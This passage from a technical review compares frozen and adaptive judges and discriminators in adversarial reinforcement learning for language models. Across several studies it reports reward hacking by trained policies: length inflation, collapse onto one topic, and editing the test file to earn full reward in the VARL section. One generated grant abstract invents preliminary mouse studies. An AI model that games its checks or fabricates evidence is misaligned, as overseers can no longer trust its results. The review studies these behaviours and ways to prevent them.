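Length is one cue that the policy can control. A classifier fitted once and then frozen gave longer responses higher scores, and the policy's average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen policy response only 7.6% of the time. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier, length stayed near 648 tokens and demonstrations outscored policy responses about 54% of the time. The win rate was 85.8% with refitting and 58.1% without. With length removed from the inputs, the two procedures had similar win rates (84.6%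 and 83.7%), so the benefit of refitting came largely from correcting the classifier's use of length.

### A judge that sees only the answer

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), from Bou and colleagues at Edison Scientific, is the closest of these methods to plain GAIL. Its judge is a separate language model that takes the prompt x and one final answer y as input, without the reasoning trace. The judge outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and D(x, y) is the probability it gives to A. It has the same training objective as GAIL's discriminator.

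The policy's reward is D itself, or zero if the output breaks the required format. The judge doesn't train on badly formatted outputs because they could leak reasoning into its input.

Using D keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the log-odds can grow without limit. With the best possible judge, the policy's average reward is

½ − ¼ Σ (p_ref − p_π)² / (p_ref + p_π)

The sum is a distance between the two distributions, so the average reward is highest, at 1/2, when the policy matches the references. In the two-action example, where the policy takes action A 50% of the time and the expert takes it 80% of the time, the average reward is 0.45.

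The policy trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 then have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.4. This should help when a cue that the policy cannot copy pushes all its scores towards zero, the case in which GAIL's reward shrank to almost nothing. The division, which RARO omits, has a drawback near a perfect match, where the remaining differences are mostly noise and are enlarged too.

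### Stabilisers and their counterparts in control

Most of the devices that keep these loops stable have a close relative in control.

| Device | Use with language models | Counterpart in control |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of earlier answers | RARO, R-AIRL, PARED, and RAL on grant abstracts | Replay buffer in Discriminator-Actor-Critic |
| Skipping updates when the judge is too accurate | RAL | The 75% cut-off in the Klask experiment |
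| Averaging the judge's weights over time | RAL on grant abstracts | A very low discriminator learning rate |
| Several discriminator steps per policy step | R-AIRL | The update ratio |
| Bounded or clipped reward | RAL, R-AIRL | The reward cap in motion-prior systems |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | All four | TRPO's limit on each policy step |
| Restricted inputs | PARED, RAL | Joint positions in place of camera images |

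RAL's gate skips the judge's update when a running average of its accuracy exceeds a threshold, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.75 for the other tasks. After at most 20 or 50 skips in a row, the judge updates anyway. Suppose that every question has one right answer and that the policy answers a share p of the questions correctly. A perfect judge can't tell the policy's right answers from the references, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2. This exceeds 0.90 only while p is below 20%, and 0.75 only while p is below 50%. The gate therefore skips updates mainly early in training, when a judge is most likely to saturate.

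Averaging the judge's weights smooths changes in the reward but also delays them. The copy of the judge that computes rewards moves 0.5% of the way towards the training copy at each update, so it takes about 138 updates to absorb half a change. Delay destabilised the damped one-number game, so averaging could plausibly prolong cycles as well as reduce noise.

TRPO limits how far each step moves from the latest policy, so the policy can eventually go anywhere. The penalty for leaving the starting model is always measured from that model, so it keeps pulling the policy back even when D is 1/2 everywhere. It therefore changes where training settles, as GAIL's entropy term does.

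RAL's judge has a learning rate ten times the policy's on multiplication and 1.5 times on grant abstracts. In control tasks, by contrast, an unregularised discriminator did best when it learned far more slowly than the policy. A high learning rate may do less harm to a pretrained judge than to a small network with random weights, although the gate also limits the judge's learning.

### Multiplication, arithmetic code and chemical formulae

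Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with known answers, training it without the checker. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it edits a short Python file so that an expression using three or four given integers reaches a target. In the third, it converts a SMILES string, a text representation of a molecule's structure, into a chemical formula. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and the policies for the three tasks have 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

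The table shows means with 95% intervals. For Countdown-Code they are average rewards, in which a well-formed but wrong solution earns 0.2.

| Training | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, reward | Formulae, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| Verifiable reward × judge's score | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
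| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | **0.945 ± 0.016** |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| RAL, largest judge | **0.949 ± 0.016** (4 billion) | **0.878 ± 0.023** (32 billion) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32 billion) |

RAL with a large judge matches the verifiable reward on the first two tasks. Its small leads don't show that it is better, because the intervals overlap and the comparison favours RAL in two ways. The researchers trained RAL for longer than the baselines, reasoning that it has to learn its reward during training. They also evaluated each method repeatedly on the held-out questions and reported its best result, which gives a longer run more chances of a lucky score. On multiplication, they evaluated RAL about twelve times on 800 questions. If the twelve checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent,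 the best score would be about 1.3 points too high, which is more than RAL's lead of 1.1 points.

The judge's size made a large difference. On multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched the verifiable reward by 3,000 steps, while the 0.6-billion judge stopped at about 86%. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges levelled off or got worse, and the only judge to overtake the verifiable reward, after 4,000 steps, was nearly 19 times the size of the policy. Results from control tasks give little reason to expect larger judges to do better, since smaller discriminators did better with human demonstrations there. A larger language model probably starts with more knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry, and the experiments do not separate the effect of that knowledge from that of what the judge learned during co-training.

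On formulae, supervised fine-tuning reached 94.5%, almost 13 points above the best RAL result. The fine-tuned models answered without writing any reasoning in all three tasks, which explains their 0.5% on four-digit multiplication. Bou and colleagues suggest that formulae need less explicit reasoning. If so, likelihood training is still hard to beat wherever a model can learn to give the answer directly, and RAL's advantage comes from letting the policy practise reasoning for which no demonstrations exist.

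RAL did clearly beat the verifiable reward on formulae. That reward is 1 for a correct formula and 0 for any other, so GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The judge can still rank the wrong answers in such a group, and RAL produced useful differences in reward in substantially more groups than the verifiable reward did.

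This ranking depends on the judge being imperfect. A perfect discriminator would give zero to every wrong formula, however close, because none of them occurs in the reference set. A real judge distinguishes near misses from reference answers less reliably, so it scores them higher than formulas that are further off. A hand-written reward that gave partial credit for nearly correct atom counts might have worked as well as the judge.

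### Grant abstracts and cycles in accuracy

The hardest task was to write an abstract for a proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. The reference set held about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 financial year. To evaluate the result, Bou and colleagues showed a real and a generated abstract side by side to five language models and to people who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD. The fooling rate is how often an evaluator mistook the real abstract for the generated one, so random guessing would give 50%.

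| Abstracts from | Fooled language models | Fooled people |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35 ± 8% | 55 ± 9% |
| Same model before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 ± 4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 ± 3% | 37 ± 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 ± 3% | 27 ± 8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 ± 3% | 21 ± 7% |

The gain is large with language-model evaluators but less certain with people, because the untrained policy already fooled them 44% of the time. If that figure is about as uncertain as RAL's, the 11-point difference could be chance. The frontier models are also a weak comparison, since they had not trained to match these abstracts.

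During training, the judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed earlier ones stayed high. Bou and colleagues interpret the cycles as a curriculum in which the policy finds a feature that fools the judge, the judge learns to discount it, and the policy must find another. The high accuracy on old abstracts supports this, because the judge would catch a policy that merely returned to an earlier trick. But the judge had already trained on those abstracts and may have memorized them. The policy's fooling rate against the outside evaluators also rose and fell, so some of the cycling was the policy losing progress. The researchers list this instability as a limitation.

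The judge could also memorise the reference abstracts. By step 2,000, each real abstract had appeared in about six rounds of training, with up to sixteen copies in each. Having the judge score held-out abstracts would show whether it had learned what grant abstracts are like or only which ones it had seen. The same kind of test exposed memorisation in the block-lifting experiments.

A related experiment asked the policy to write a plausible research abstract without giving it a title or subject. All 5,000 references were biomedical. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge learned to write almost only biomedical abstracts. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. With a frozen judge, the policy collapsed onto one narrow topic. The reward and the judge's accuracy again followed a sawtooth pattern, even though this experiment didn't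 use averaged weights, so averaging cannot be the only cause of the cycles.

### Quality or resemblance?

A discriminator's labels record only whether an answer came from the references or from the policy. Answer quality therefore affects the reward only through the choice of references, and only where the policy's answers still differ from them.

Multiplication and formula tasks cannot separate the two. Each question has one right answer, so a correct answer from the policy is identical to the reference. This makes the judge's task unusually simple, because there is no style to detect and false negatives do limited harm. When the policy gets 95% of the products right, even a perfect judge is only 52.5% accurate at telling its answers from the references, yet it still scores every right answer above every wrong one. The actual judge's accuracy was also close to chance, and its scores still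 tracked the size of the policy's errors.

Countdown-Code is more informative because many expressions can reach the same target. GPT-5.5 wrote the references, so the judge could have rewarded GPT-5.5's style instead of correct arithmetic. The judge's accuracy stayed above chance, which suggests it detected some stylistic difference. The policy's solutions still became about as accurate as those of a policy trained on the verifiable reward.

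In two tasks, however, the judge learned from a description of correctness as well as reference answers. One task's prompt stated that a valid reference uses each number exactly once and reaches the target, and the multiplication prompt described references as exact products. Only the formula prompt gave no such description.

Cai and colleagues had RARO's critic compare answers in a knockout tournament. All the answers came from the policy, so the critic could not choose between them by origin. With 16 answers per problem, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3% to 53.6%, which indicates that the critic could recognise better mathematics. But a model trained on the verifiable reward improved at a similar rate under the same procedure, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from adversarial training.

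In open-ended writing, responses can improve while becoming less like the reference answers, and they can also resemble those answers closely while making false claims. Applying PARED after supervised fine-tuning produced responses that won more comparisons, even though their eight measured properties moved further from those of the demonstrations. The RAL policy, given only the title of a grant proposal on treating kidney injury, wrote an abstract saying that preliminary studies in mice had shown the proposed nanomedicine to work better than the most advanced drug in development. The policy had invented the studies, but the abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. Real abstracts also report promising preliminary results, and a judge that reads only the title and the abstract cannot check them. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both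 the policy and the judge.

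## Does an adaptive judge resist reward hacking better than a frozen one?

A frozen judge gives the same answer the same score throughout training. If it scores a trick such as padding too highly, the policy can keep collecting the extra reward for the whole run. An adaptive judge overrates the trick only until later updates correct the score, so the policy has less time to exploit it.

How strongly a discriminator corrects for a trick such as padding answers depends on how often the policy uses it. A frozen judge that favours padding might give padded answers 0.9 and others 0.6, whatever the policy does. If 1% of the reference answers are padded, the best discriminator's scores depend on how the policy's rate of padding compares with that 1%.

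| Share of the policy's answers with padding | D, padded answer | D, other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.91 |

This protection works only if the judge can detect the padding and the references rarely contain it. The judge must also start penalizing padding before nearly all answers contain it, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group, so the policy can unlearn a trick only while some of its answers don't use it. Once 98% of answers are padded, only about 15% of groups of eight contain an unpadded one. A judge trained on correctness labels can learn to penalize a trick before the policy overuses it, but only if the labels expose the trick.

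A fair test would start two runs from the same policy and judge, and update the judge in only one of them. Wiliński and colleagues came close to this with PARED, where refitting the classifier helped mainly by correcting how it used length. In most other comparisons, the two runs differ in more than whether the judge is updated.

### A critic that looks for one mistake

*RLAC* (2025) offers the cleanest comparison. It trains a critic alongside a policy that writes short biographies or code. The critic reads each output and names one claim that is probably false, or one test that the code will probably fail. An external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia or runs the test. If the critic was right, it gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The method has no reference set, so the critic is an adaptive judge trained on correctness labels, not a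 discriminator.

The researchers repeated the training with a critic that never changed, and again with an updated critic whose validator gave random verdicts. The table shows the average number of facts in an eight-sentence biography written by a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
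| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Updated critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The policy trained with the frozen critic did slightly better on the study's main measure, the share of facts that were correct. The researchers discount this result because the policy achieved it by stating fewer facts. Their objection is reasonable if biographies should be informative, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer that policy, which made about one fewer error per biography.

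The critics themselves differed more clearly. The validator soon found that about 81% of the facts the frozen critic singled out were correct. Since 82.5% of all facts in the final biographies were correct, the critic was probably doing little better than choosing facts at random. With the updated critic, only about 60% of the facts it singled out were correct after 16 rounds, compared with 82% of all facts in the final biographies. It could still find errors. (These comparisons are rough, because the critics' figures come from training and the others from held-out topics.)

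The code experiment had a similar result. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, which the policy learned to pass without fixing its underlying bugs. But the effect on the final code was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the updated one, a difference of two problems between the critics.

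In both experiments, an exploit could succeed only if the critic missed it, because the validator still checked every objection. When the validator's verdicts were random, updating the critic did not help, and the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

### Freezing a chat discriminator

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compare frozen and updated discriminators more directly. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of the larger model's answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one number, f(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. It minimises

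−log σ( f(x, teacher's answer) − f(x, student's answer) )

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer outscores the student's. The student's reward is f(x, y) for its own answer, which GRPO compares with the scores of seven other answers to the same prompt.

For the frozen condition, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then kept the student fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, froze the discriminator, and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. The researchers saw no such runaway growth when they kept updating the discriminator.

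This supports the claimed mechanism, but the two discriminators had different training histories. The frozen one had trained for two epochs against a single version of the student, while the updated one had trained alongside the student from the first epoch onward. The longer training against one version may have made the frozen discriminator easier to exploit. Freezing a copy of GAD's own discriminator partway through a run would have distinguished between the two explanations.

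Updating the judge did not entirely stop students from writing longer answers. On the main test set, all five GAD students wrote longer answers than they had before training, and 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. Students trained only by fine-tuning stayed within about 3% of the teacher's length. The tendency toward longer answers may be stronger than these figures suggest, because Chi and colleagues considered only checkpoints whose answers had an acceptable length, then reported the one that scored highest with GPT-4o.

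The discriminator also needed a warm-up. With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on the main test set, where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's reference answers. Without the warm-up, it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. Using a discriminator about twice as large didn't help. Larger judges did help in RAL, perhaps because RAL skips updates when its judge becomes too accurate.

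### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

The most striking failure of a frozen judge came when Bou and colleagues asked a policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a subject. At the last checkpoint of the frozen-judge run, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics, mostly on Pacific oysters, though the wording and measurements varied. The policy trained with RAL kept to biomedicine without a lasting loss of variety.

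The two judges differed in more than whether their weights changed.

| | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Input | A generated abstract beside a real one | One abstract |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |
| Training on the references | None | Throughout the run |
| Prompt names biomedicine as the subject | Yes | No |

Some of these differences favoured the frozen judge. Haiku had a real abstract for comparison and a prompt describing the real ones as medical or biomedical, but it still accepted oyster abstracts as real. When a separate evaluation prompt excluded environmental toxicology, the same model classed few of that run's abstracts as biomedical. Haiku could therefore make the distinction when asked directly, and a clearer training prompt might have kept the policy on the right subject without any updates to the judge.

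A clearer prompt would probably not have prevented the repetition. One abstract about oysters is plausible, and a frozen judge that compares one generated abstract with one real abstract can't detect that nearly all the others are about oysters too. A discriminator can learn to detect this because it trains on the policy's recent abstracts as negative examples. If 98% of them are about oysters and almost none of the references are, the best discriminator scores an oyster abstract close to zero.

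The reward of 0 or 1 may have made recovery harder. If Haiku accepts all eight abstracts in a group, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor a more unusual one. A run with the same Qwen judge, trained on the references and then frozen, would have tested the value of updating. The experiment shows that one prompted judge failed where RAL succeeded, but not how much of the difference came from continued updates.

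### Adding a discriminator to a fixed reward

Two other studies keep a fixed reward and add an adaptive discriminator. Neither reports results for a frozen discriminator in its main experiments, so they give more direct evidence that the extra reward helps than that updating the discriminator helps.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to accompany a melody with chords while someone plays it. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy learned to repeat a few safe chords. The reward penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoids that penalty. One musician complained that a system trained on this reward "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

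The added discriminator receives the chords without the melody and learns to distinguish the policy's sequences from those in a dataset of songs. Its reward is GAIL's −log(1 − D). After a warm-up, the discriminator stays frozen unless this reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. It therefore updates only when it tends to misclassify the policy's sequences as coming from the dataset.

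In simulations with recorded melodies, the policy kept its harmony and produced more varied chords than an otherwise identical policy without the discriminator. Twelve experienced musicians then played live with three anonymous systems. The adversarially trained system had the highest average rating on all three questions. It was significantly better than ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning, at adapting quickly and giving the musicians a sense of control. The live test doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the musicians did not play with the otherwise identical policy, and the version of ReaLchords they played with had trained on one dataset instead of three and lacked a term that rewards varied output.

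Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the discriminator a different role. Their method, VARL, multiplies its score by a verifier's score:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter policy had to write an arithmetic expression in one file and return a second file, containing the test, unchanged. The training reward came from running whatever test the policy returned, so the policy could earn full reward by editing the test. Policies trained on this reward alone edited the test more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. VARL reduced the rate to 1% and raised the share of problems solved correctly from 20% to 60%.

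Cheating became more common around step 30 of the VARL run and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy. This explanation fits the mechanism, but a frozen discriminator that already gave edited tests a low score might also have reduced the cheating.

The final rate is harder to explain, because matching the demonstrations does not by itself account for it. 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, so an ideal discriminator for a policy that cheats 1% of the time would score cheating answers 0.91 and honest ones 0.48, which would encourage more cheating. The policy may have stayed honest because it rarely tried the trick again, or because the discriminator was imperfect.

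Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them also matters. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems honestly, D is 0.5 for an honest attempt, and D is 0.01 for an edited test. If the two rewards are added, an honest attempt earns 0.70 on average and cheating earns 1.01. If they are multiplied, an honest attempt earns 0.10 on average and cheating earns 0.01. Damani and colleagues found that multiplication worked much better on this task. On a bug-fixing task, where the policy had no comparable shortcut, the choice made little difference.

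The VARL story-writing experiment replaces the correctness check with a frozen language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compares each story with a human one. With this reward alone, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding VARL's discriminator kept the stories closer to the human mix of styles with little loss of quality. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, and it preferred those from the policy trained on the frozen judge alone only slightly more often.

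The discriminator could also make training less stable. In the main story experiment, it received short summaries of plot, style and tone. When it received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The discriminator kept updating, as PARED's did, but here the updates did not stabilize story length.

### Exploits that return

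If a discriminator trains only on the policy's latest answers, it may lose the ability to detect tricks that the policy has stopped using. Suppose the policy stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator's negative examples are now refusals, so it gets little further training on invented facts. The policy could later return to inventing facts and earn a high reward again.

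*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on GAD. It replaced half of each discriminator batch with the student's earlier answers, paired with the original prompts and the teacher's answers. The student still trained only on new answers, and the discriminator received the same amount of training with or without this change.

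Replay makes the reward less responsive to the current policy. In the researchers' example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The best GAD discriminator scores A above B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

If half of the negative examples come from a pool in which A and B are equally common, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward is still higher for A but depends less on any one version of the student. Ma and colleagues prove that replay reduces the average squared error in the reward if it removes more random error than the bias it adds. They assume this condition and do not show that it holds for their trained models.

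In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times without replay and once with it. During these brief dips, it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. Its accuracy without replay averaged 89%, so it could easily distinguish the student from the teacher for most of the run. Replay also raised average chat scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two student models and three evaluators. These gains were consistent but small, and the researchers caution that the comparisons share prompts and scoring rules.

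In these experiments, GAD without replay scored only 0.1 to 2.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the student and evaluator. An updated discriminator can therefore be more stable than a frozen one and still improve little on a method that needs no judge.

The stored answers cover only the last 16 updates, so the student could still return to an older trick once the discriminator no longer detects it. For grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues sampled from the last 500 batches. A longer history covers more old tricks, but it also bases the reward less on the current policy's answers.

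### Faults that updates do not correct

An adaptive judge can learn to penalise a fault only if its training data marks the fault as undesirable. If the labels only distinguish references from generated answers, the judge does not learn to penalise a fault that is equally common in both. RAL's training therefore did little to teach its judge to reject the invented mouse studies in the kidney abstract, and more updates would make such claims resemble real ones more closely without making them true.

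The source of correctness labels may itself be flawed. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts RLAC to questions about social situations, which neither Wikipedia nor a test can settle. Copies of one language model serve as policy, critic and validator, and only the validator stays frozen. The critic can still adapt to the policy, but the final verdict again comes from a frozen judge. The policy can then be rewarded for wrong answers that the validator accepts, and the critic for unfounded objections that the validator upholds.

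The case for updating the judge is strongest when a fault is visible in the answers, rare in the references and likely to become more common as the policy exploits it. Excessive length, repeated themes and edited tests are faults of this kind. Even then, a frozen judge can sometimes do as well if its designer knows about the fault in advance, as PARED showed by removing length from the inputs. Updating is more useful against tricks nobody has anticipated, provided the judge can detect them while the policy still produces some answers without them.

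## Where does the comparison with language-model judges break down?

The findings from control concern a discriminator that compares the policy with a fixed reference set. A judge that adapts with a language model may have no such set, and its training labels may depend on the policy or on the judge itself. The source of those labels largely determines where the policy and judge can converge.

### Where the judge's labels come from

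A loop with human-written references is closest to GAIL. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses one language model as both generator and discriminator. The generator reads a few real examples and writes a new one. The discriminator then reads an example and answers "Real" or "Fake", and D is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. In the paper's proof, as in GAIL's derivation, the generator matches the references' distribution at the end point, but neither shows that alternating updates reach that point. In the paper's experiments, the method beat supervised fine-tuning and earlier self-play methods on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

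The references can also come from the policy, as in *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and those with a correct final answer go into a buffer that serves as the reference set. An AIRL discriminator then learns to distinguish the buffer's reasoning steps from the policy's current ones. New correct solutions keep entering the buffer during training, so the reference set changes with the policy.

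Such a discriminator is really learning about correctness. Suppose the buffer holds only the current policy's correct solutions to a question, and let c be the policy's chance of answering it correctly. By Bayes' rule, the best discriminator's odds for a partial solution are

D/(1 − D) = (chance of a correct answer after these steps) / c

If the policy solves the question 40% of the time, a step that raises the chance of success to 80% scores log 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers it to 10% scores −1.39. This may explain how the method learns to score individual steps when only final answers are labeled. Training also doesn't push the discriminator to favor one correct method over another, because the references contain each method in the same proportion as the policy's own correct solutions.

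The resulting 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.9% before training. Jin and colleagues also varied the mix of rewards. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the policy scored 76.6% with a correctness reward alone, 79.4% with the learned reward alone and 80.2% with the two weighted equally. Even when used alone, the learned reward depended on the correctness check, which selected the references. All the training problems had checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the method works for open-ended writing.

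Other judges learn from correctness labels more directly. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides a solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and a smaller language model judges each slice sound or unsound. The policy's reward adds the average verdict to a separate reward for a correct final answer. The judge trains on GAIL's objective, with slices of reference reasoning as the real examples, and also receives a reward when its verdicts agree with the correctness of the final answer.

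The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Judge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None, correctness reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Fixed | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Updated on correctness | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Updated on reference slices | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Updated on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

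Updating the judge helped in both years, but the full gain over a fixed judge was less than one question on a 30-question exam. Correctness labels helped less than reference slices, perhaps because the policy already had a separate reward for correct answers. The labels are also noisy. If a solution has twenty slices and one arithmetic error, all twenty are labeled unsound because the final answer is wrong.

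### Labels without references or a correctness check

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained wrote several answers to a prompt and scored them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected examples for the next update. A judge like this has no outside evidence to correct a mistaken preference. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) warns that the procedure can reinforce the judge's biases.

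Their system has three models. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Solver trains to raise its scores, and the Challenger trains to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly. The Judge learns from pairs of answers, but its own scores do not decide which answer in a pair is better. The labels come from two assumptions about how the answers arose:

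- The Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than the Solver's answer in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first iteration, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver's answers but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answers. The Judge trained on equal numbers of both, so about 55% of its first labels were right by this measure. Agreement on the assembled answers passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70–80%, while agreement on the Solver's answers fell to about 66%. The labels became more reliable overall, but the assumptions behind them were sometimes badly wrong.

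Updating an 8-billion-parameter Judge instead of freezing it still raised the average score, from 52.7 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 16.4 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. The run with the frozen Judge kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off, while the run with the updated Judge improved through the tenth.

Most of the total gain did not require updating the Judge, which the paper calls the key driver of this sustained improvement. Before training, the averages were 44.9 on checkable tasks and 9.6 on open-ended ones, and training with the frozen Judge produced about 80% and 60% of the respective improvements. The choice of frozen Judge also mattered. Training with a frozen 3-billion-parameter Judge gave an average of 19.6 on the open-ended tasks, 3.2 points higher than with the larger frozen Judge. Updating the larger Judge added only slightly more, 4.4 points.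 The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run, which may have slightly inflated all the final scores.

### A toy model of self-reinforcement

A toy model shows what can happen when labels favor the answers a policy already gives most often. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the reward for each is the logarithm of how often the policy currently gives it. Under the update rule from the earlier two-action example, with a step size of 1, each update squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a 60% share becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The table compares this reward with a discriminator's log-odds reward when 80% of the references are A.

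| Reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own frequency | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Own frequency | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| Discriminator | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Discriminator | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With the discriminator, both runs end at the frequency in the references. With the self-reinforcing reward, the end depends on the start, and a small initial preference grows until one answer has almost disappeared. If A is correct, the policy improves when it is already right more than half the time and gets worse when it is not. (In the AIRL-S setting, if both answers were correct, the best discriminator would score them equally and A's share would stay wherever it started.)

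A fixed reference set can stabilise the loop if it has enough influence. Suppose the reward is the discriminator's log-odds plus w times the log of the policy's own frequency. At w = 0.5, the policy settles at 94% A instead of 80%, wherever it starts. At w = 1, A's share rises towards 100%. A judge with good references can therefore distort the policy's behaviour if it also favours what the policy already does.

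No system discussed here uses exactly this reward. Majority voting is fairly close, since it rewards an answer for agreeing with most of the policy's other answers. R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model trains on tasks it creates itself, uses majority voting. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero's scores peaked after two iterations and then declined. Self-reinforcement could explain the decline, but the comparison did not test this.

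### Quality instead of origin

A discriminator estimates where an answer came from, whereas a judge usually estimates how good it is. A discriminator does not penalise an error that is as common in the references as in the policy's answers, which limits how good the policy can become through imitation. A judge of quality can penalise that error, and can reward an answer better than any of the references. Chu and colleagues include assembled answers in the Judge's training so that it learns to recognise answers better than the Solver's usual ones.

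The same change removes a protection, because a judge of quality does not lower an answer's score just because the policy overuses that answer. Suppose the judge scores answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.8, although B is better. A policy that maximises this score settles on A, and only new evidence about quality can correct the mistake.

A judge that scores answers by their origin can also penalise good ones. Wu, Wang and Yao object that SPIN, an earlier self-play method, treats every reference as better than every generated answer, so it penalises a correct solution that uses different words. Their own discriminator does not fully avoid this problem, because the formula in their proof gives an optimal output of zero for a correct answer that never occurs in the reference distribution.

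In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used their method purely for imitation. They trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to train a policy. Human experts could distinguish the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time without this training and 55.9% of the time with it. The training made the policy's style much more like Gemini's, but the test did not measure whether the policy's reasoning had improved.

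Their main method judges correctness and origin in a single verdict. When the policy writes a sound slice that leads to a correct answer, the origin signal lowers the verdict and the correctness signal raises it. VARL avoids this conflict by scoring the two separately.

### Knowledge and biases from before the loop

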